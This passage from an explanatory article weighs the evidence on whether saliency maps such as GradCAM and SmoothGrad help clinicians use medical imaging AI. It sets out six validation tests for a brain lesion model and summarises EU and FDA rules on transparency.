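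The contrast is clearer in the eight studies that Ud Din and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias. In one, 97 clinicians said GradCAM maps were understandable and trustworthy, but nobody measured their diagnoses. In another, 45 emergency physicians used GradCAM maps in routine work with chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses. In a third, with 28 clinicians and breast cancer images, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy. A fourth found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation.

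Some studies report better accuracy with maps, but many of them are small. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without GradCAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster. Since they had already seen every image once, familiarity could explain part of both gains.

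Safety has the least evidence. Both studies with a positive result used formats designed to make doctors compare alternatives, such as similar cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had drawn those heatmaps by hand, so faults in an attribution method can't explain the result.

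### Six tests for a lesion model

Researchers rarely test maps formally before recommending them. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a count of 490 deep learning studies in radiology, of which 179 used explanation methods and only one formally measured their quality. Informal checks are more common. In *Streamlit Application and Deep Learning Model for Brain Metastasis Monitoring*, for example, a neuroradiologist, an oncologist and a neurosurgeon judged whether GradCAM and SmoothGrad maps matched the usual signs of tumour growth. Their approval shows that the maps were plausible, but not that they were faithful to the model.

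Suppose a hospital wants to use a network that estimates white matter lesion volume from FLAIR scans, and to show doctors a SmoothGrad map with each estimate. Six tests would cover the main ways the map could fail.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Done for SmoothGrad on brain MRI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task with a known answer | The method misses the relevant region on this kind of scan and network | Whether the map is right for the network the hospital will use | Yes, on UK Biobank, with two convolutional networks |
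| Simple baselines | A map that needs no trained network would do as well | Whether the network itself relies on brightness or edges | Siegel and colleagues report none |
| Repeated training | The result depends on one lucky run | Errors that the method makes every time | For age prediction, not for lesions |
| Shortcut checks | The network relies on the scanner or the preprocessing steps that were tested | Shortcuts that nobody thought of | No |
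| Single-patient accuracy | A good average hides frequent failures | Failures in rare kinds of patient | Partly |
| Reader study | The map makes no difference to doctors, or makes them worse | Effects on patients' health and on doctors' skills over years | For gliomas, not for lesions |

**A task with a known answer.** The hospital could train the same kind of network, on scans from its own type of scanner, to predict only the volume of lesions in the left frontal lobe. Total lesion volume is a poor target for this test because the network could predict it from proxy features such as the ventricles. To remove such proxies, the hospital would select training scans so that left frontal lesion volume is unrelated to age, ventricle size and the volume of lesions elsewhere. The network would also not need the rest of the brain for context, because the target is not a corrected measure. A correct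 map should highlight the left frontal lesions and leave equally bright lesions on the right side blank.

The lesion task of Siegel and colleagues is less strict. They scored the maps against outlines drawn by a program called BIANCA, so a correct map loses credit wherever the program made a mistake. Their target was only the volume of lesions near the ventricles, but they don't state whether the outlines exclude lesions deeper in the white matter. If the outlines include those lesions, a map could gain credit for highlighting lesions that were not part of the target.

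**Simple baselines.** Lesions are among the brightest spots on a FLAIR scan, so a map of the brightest voxels is an even more important baseline here than an edge filter. Suppose a patient's lesions fill 0.3 percent of the brain. A SmoothGrad map with an RMA of 0.30 would have 100 times the score of a random map, but if the brightest voxels alone reached 0.40, the SmoothGrad score would be no evidence that the map reflects the network. The map could still be right, because the network may well use brightness. The left frontal task could settle whether it does, since brightness alone doesn't distinguish the two sides. The hospital should also test two other baselines, the average lesion outline of other patients and a SmoothGrad map from a network with random weights.

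**Repeated training.** If ten networks with different random starts gave RMAs between 0.55 and 0.60, the hospital could expect a similar result from the next network. If they ranged from 0.20 to 0.60, it would have to test the exact network it plans to use, and test again after every update that changes the weights. Siegel and colleagues trained three networks for age prediction and averaged their results, but reported no repeated runs for lesions.

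**Shortcut checks.** Suppose half of the scans come from a memory clinic, where patients have an average of 10 cubic centimetres of lesions, and half from a general clinic, where the average is 4. Each clinic has its own scanner, and the standard deviation within each clinic is 3. A network that recognises only the scanner can then predict 10 or 4, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.50:

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{variance between clinics}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{3^2}{3^2+3^2} = 0.50$$

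Within either clinic, its $R^2$ would be zero. The hospital should therefore calculate accuracy separately for each scanner. A map might not reveal the problem, because the difference between two scanners can be a slight change in contrast across the whole brain. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes this kind of shortcut in mammography, where networks learned the characteristics of one manufacturer's images and did worse on equipment from others.

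Scanning the same volunteers on both machines would be a more direct check, because their lesions would be the same in both scans. The hospital could also repeat the skull removal and registration with different software and see whether the estimates or the maps change. UK Biobank can't replace these checks, since the scans Siegel and colleagues used came from a single scanner model.

**Single-patient accuracy.** Siegel and colleagues' group lesion map averages the maps of the 1 percent of people with the most lesions. If these people came from the test set, there were about 44 of them, and averaging would reduce independent noise by a factor of more than six. A doctor looking at a single patient's map does not get this noise reduction.

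Siegel and colleagues calculated RMA for each person before averaging, which is better than scoring an average map. But if 90 patients have an RMA of 0.70 and 10 have an RMA of 0, the average is still 0.63. The hospital would need the full spread of scores, the share of individual lesions that the maps highlight, and separate results for patients with few lesions.

The evaluation should also include patients without lesions. Siegel and colleagues scale each map to its own 99th percentile, so even a map with only weak scores has bright spots. If a hospital's software did the same, a doctor could mistake those spots for a finding.

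To avoid the weakness of the neurosurgeon trial, the hospital could run a reader study that randomly assigns doctors to see the estimate alone, with its map, or with a map from another patient. If the wrong patient's map helped as much as the right one, the benefit would come from taking a second look. The study would also need many wrong estimates. The neurosurgeons saw only three patients for whom the network was wrong, too few to tell whether a map helps doctors catch errors.

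Jin and colleagues compare such studies to the phases of drug trials. Their own study is phase II, which tests doctors with AI on a simulated task, and phase III would be a larger randomised trial in clinical practice. Ud Din and colleagues call for trials at several hospitals that fix the analysis in advance and include some deliberately wrong predictions. They found no study that measured what happened to patients.

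### Other networks, scans and patients

The evidence for SmoothGrad on tasks with a known answer comes from convolutional networks applied to structural MRI scans of UK Biobank volunteers. Siegel and colleagues say researchers still need to test transformers, functional MRI, diffusion MRI and varied clinical datasets.

Each of these could change the result. Transformers combine information from distant parts of the input in their early layers, so their gradients may have different kinds of noise. Thomas and colleagues did test SmoothGrad on functional MRI, but without a mask known to contain the signal. Diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue, combines many images per person, so a useful map may also need to show which images mattered.

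Hospital patients differ from research volunteers too. They may have had strokes or operations, and may move more in the scanner. A metal implant could leave a few very bright voxels, which would raise SmoothGrad's noise level over the whole brain.

The University of Tübingen project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* may close some of these gaps. It runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2028. The researchers plan to compare explanation methods across network designs and clinically relevant patterns, and to release benchmarks, open software and guidelines for good practice. Their summary doesn't mention tests with doctors, so the project may not show whether a validated map improves decisions.

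### Four views on clinical use

Siegel and colleagues think researchers should validate maps and then use them. They recommend SmoothGrad as a starting point for brain MRI, advise caution with GradCAM, and consider LRP provisional until someone develops rules for brain scans. They also suggest re-examining earlier studies that drew strong conclusions from the exact location of GradCAM or LRP scores. Their benchmark supports this advice for choosing a method in research, but it gives much weaker support for showing maps to doctors because it doesn't measure any decisions.

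A more cautious view is that maps belong in research and debugging. A developer who sees high scores at the edge of the scan can crop the edge and rerun the network to check whether the map was right. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't do this. Chapagai and colleagues' results fit this view, since their map-based measure helped spot almost no errors beyond those the network's own confidence could reveal.

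*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* takes a position between these two. It recommends that radiologists use explanations to question a prediction, but never as proof that it is correct. If two methods disagree strongly, radiologists should ask the vendor for validation data instead of picking the map that matches their intuition. The review also presents a strong argument for preferring a network that is interpretable by design where it performs equally well.

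Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and that thorough validation on internal and external data is a more direct way to ensure safety. The neurosurgeon trial supports their view, because the prediction produced most of the gain without a map.

But a test on new patients exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those patients. A network that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain will look accurate at every hospital where most such patients already have a drain. A faithful map could prompt someone to test the network on X-rays without drains, and that test would provide the evidence. Using maps this way requires much less proof than showing them to doctors, because a wrong map wastes one of the developer's experiments but doesn't affect a patient's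 treatment.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover human oversight, performance and limitations. But according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not apply to medical devices, and the EU's data protection law doesn't create a general right to a technical explanation either.

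The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses images, however well it explains its output. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency. They recommend that manufacturers tell users about a device's purpose, performance, limitations and data and, where appropriate, how the model works.

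The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, gives more detailed advice. It has appendices on usability testing and on model cards, which are short summaries of a model for its users. The draft is marked nonbinding and "not for implementation", and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which is for lower-priority documents.

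Regulators who demand transparency don't necessarily require a particular explanation method, and the field has no accepted standard for map quality. A hospital that wants results from the six tests will therefore probably have to ask the manufacturer for them or run the tests itself.
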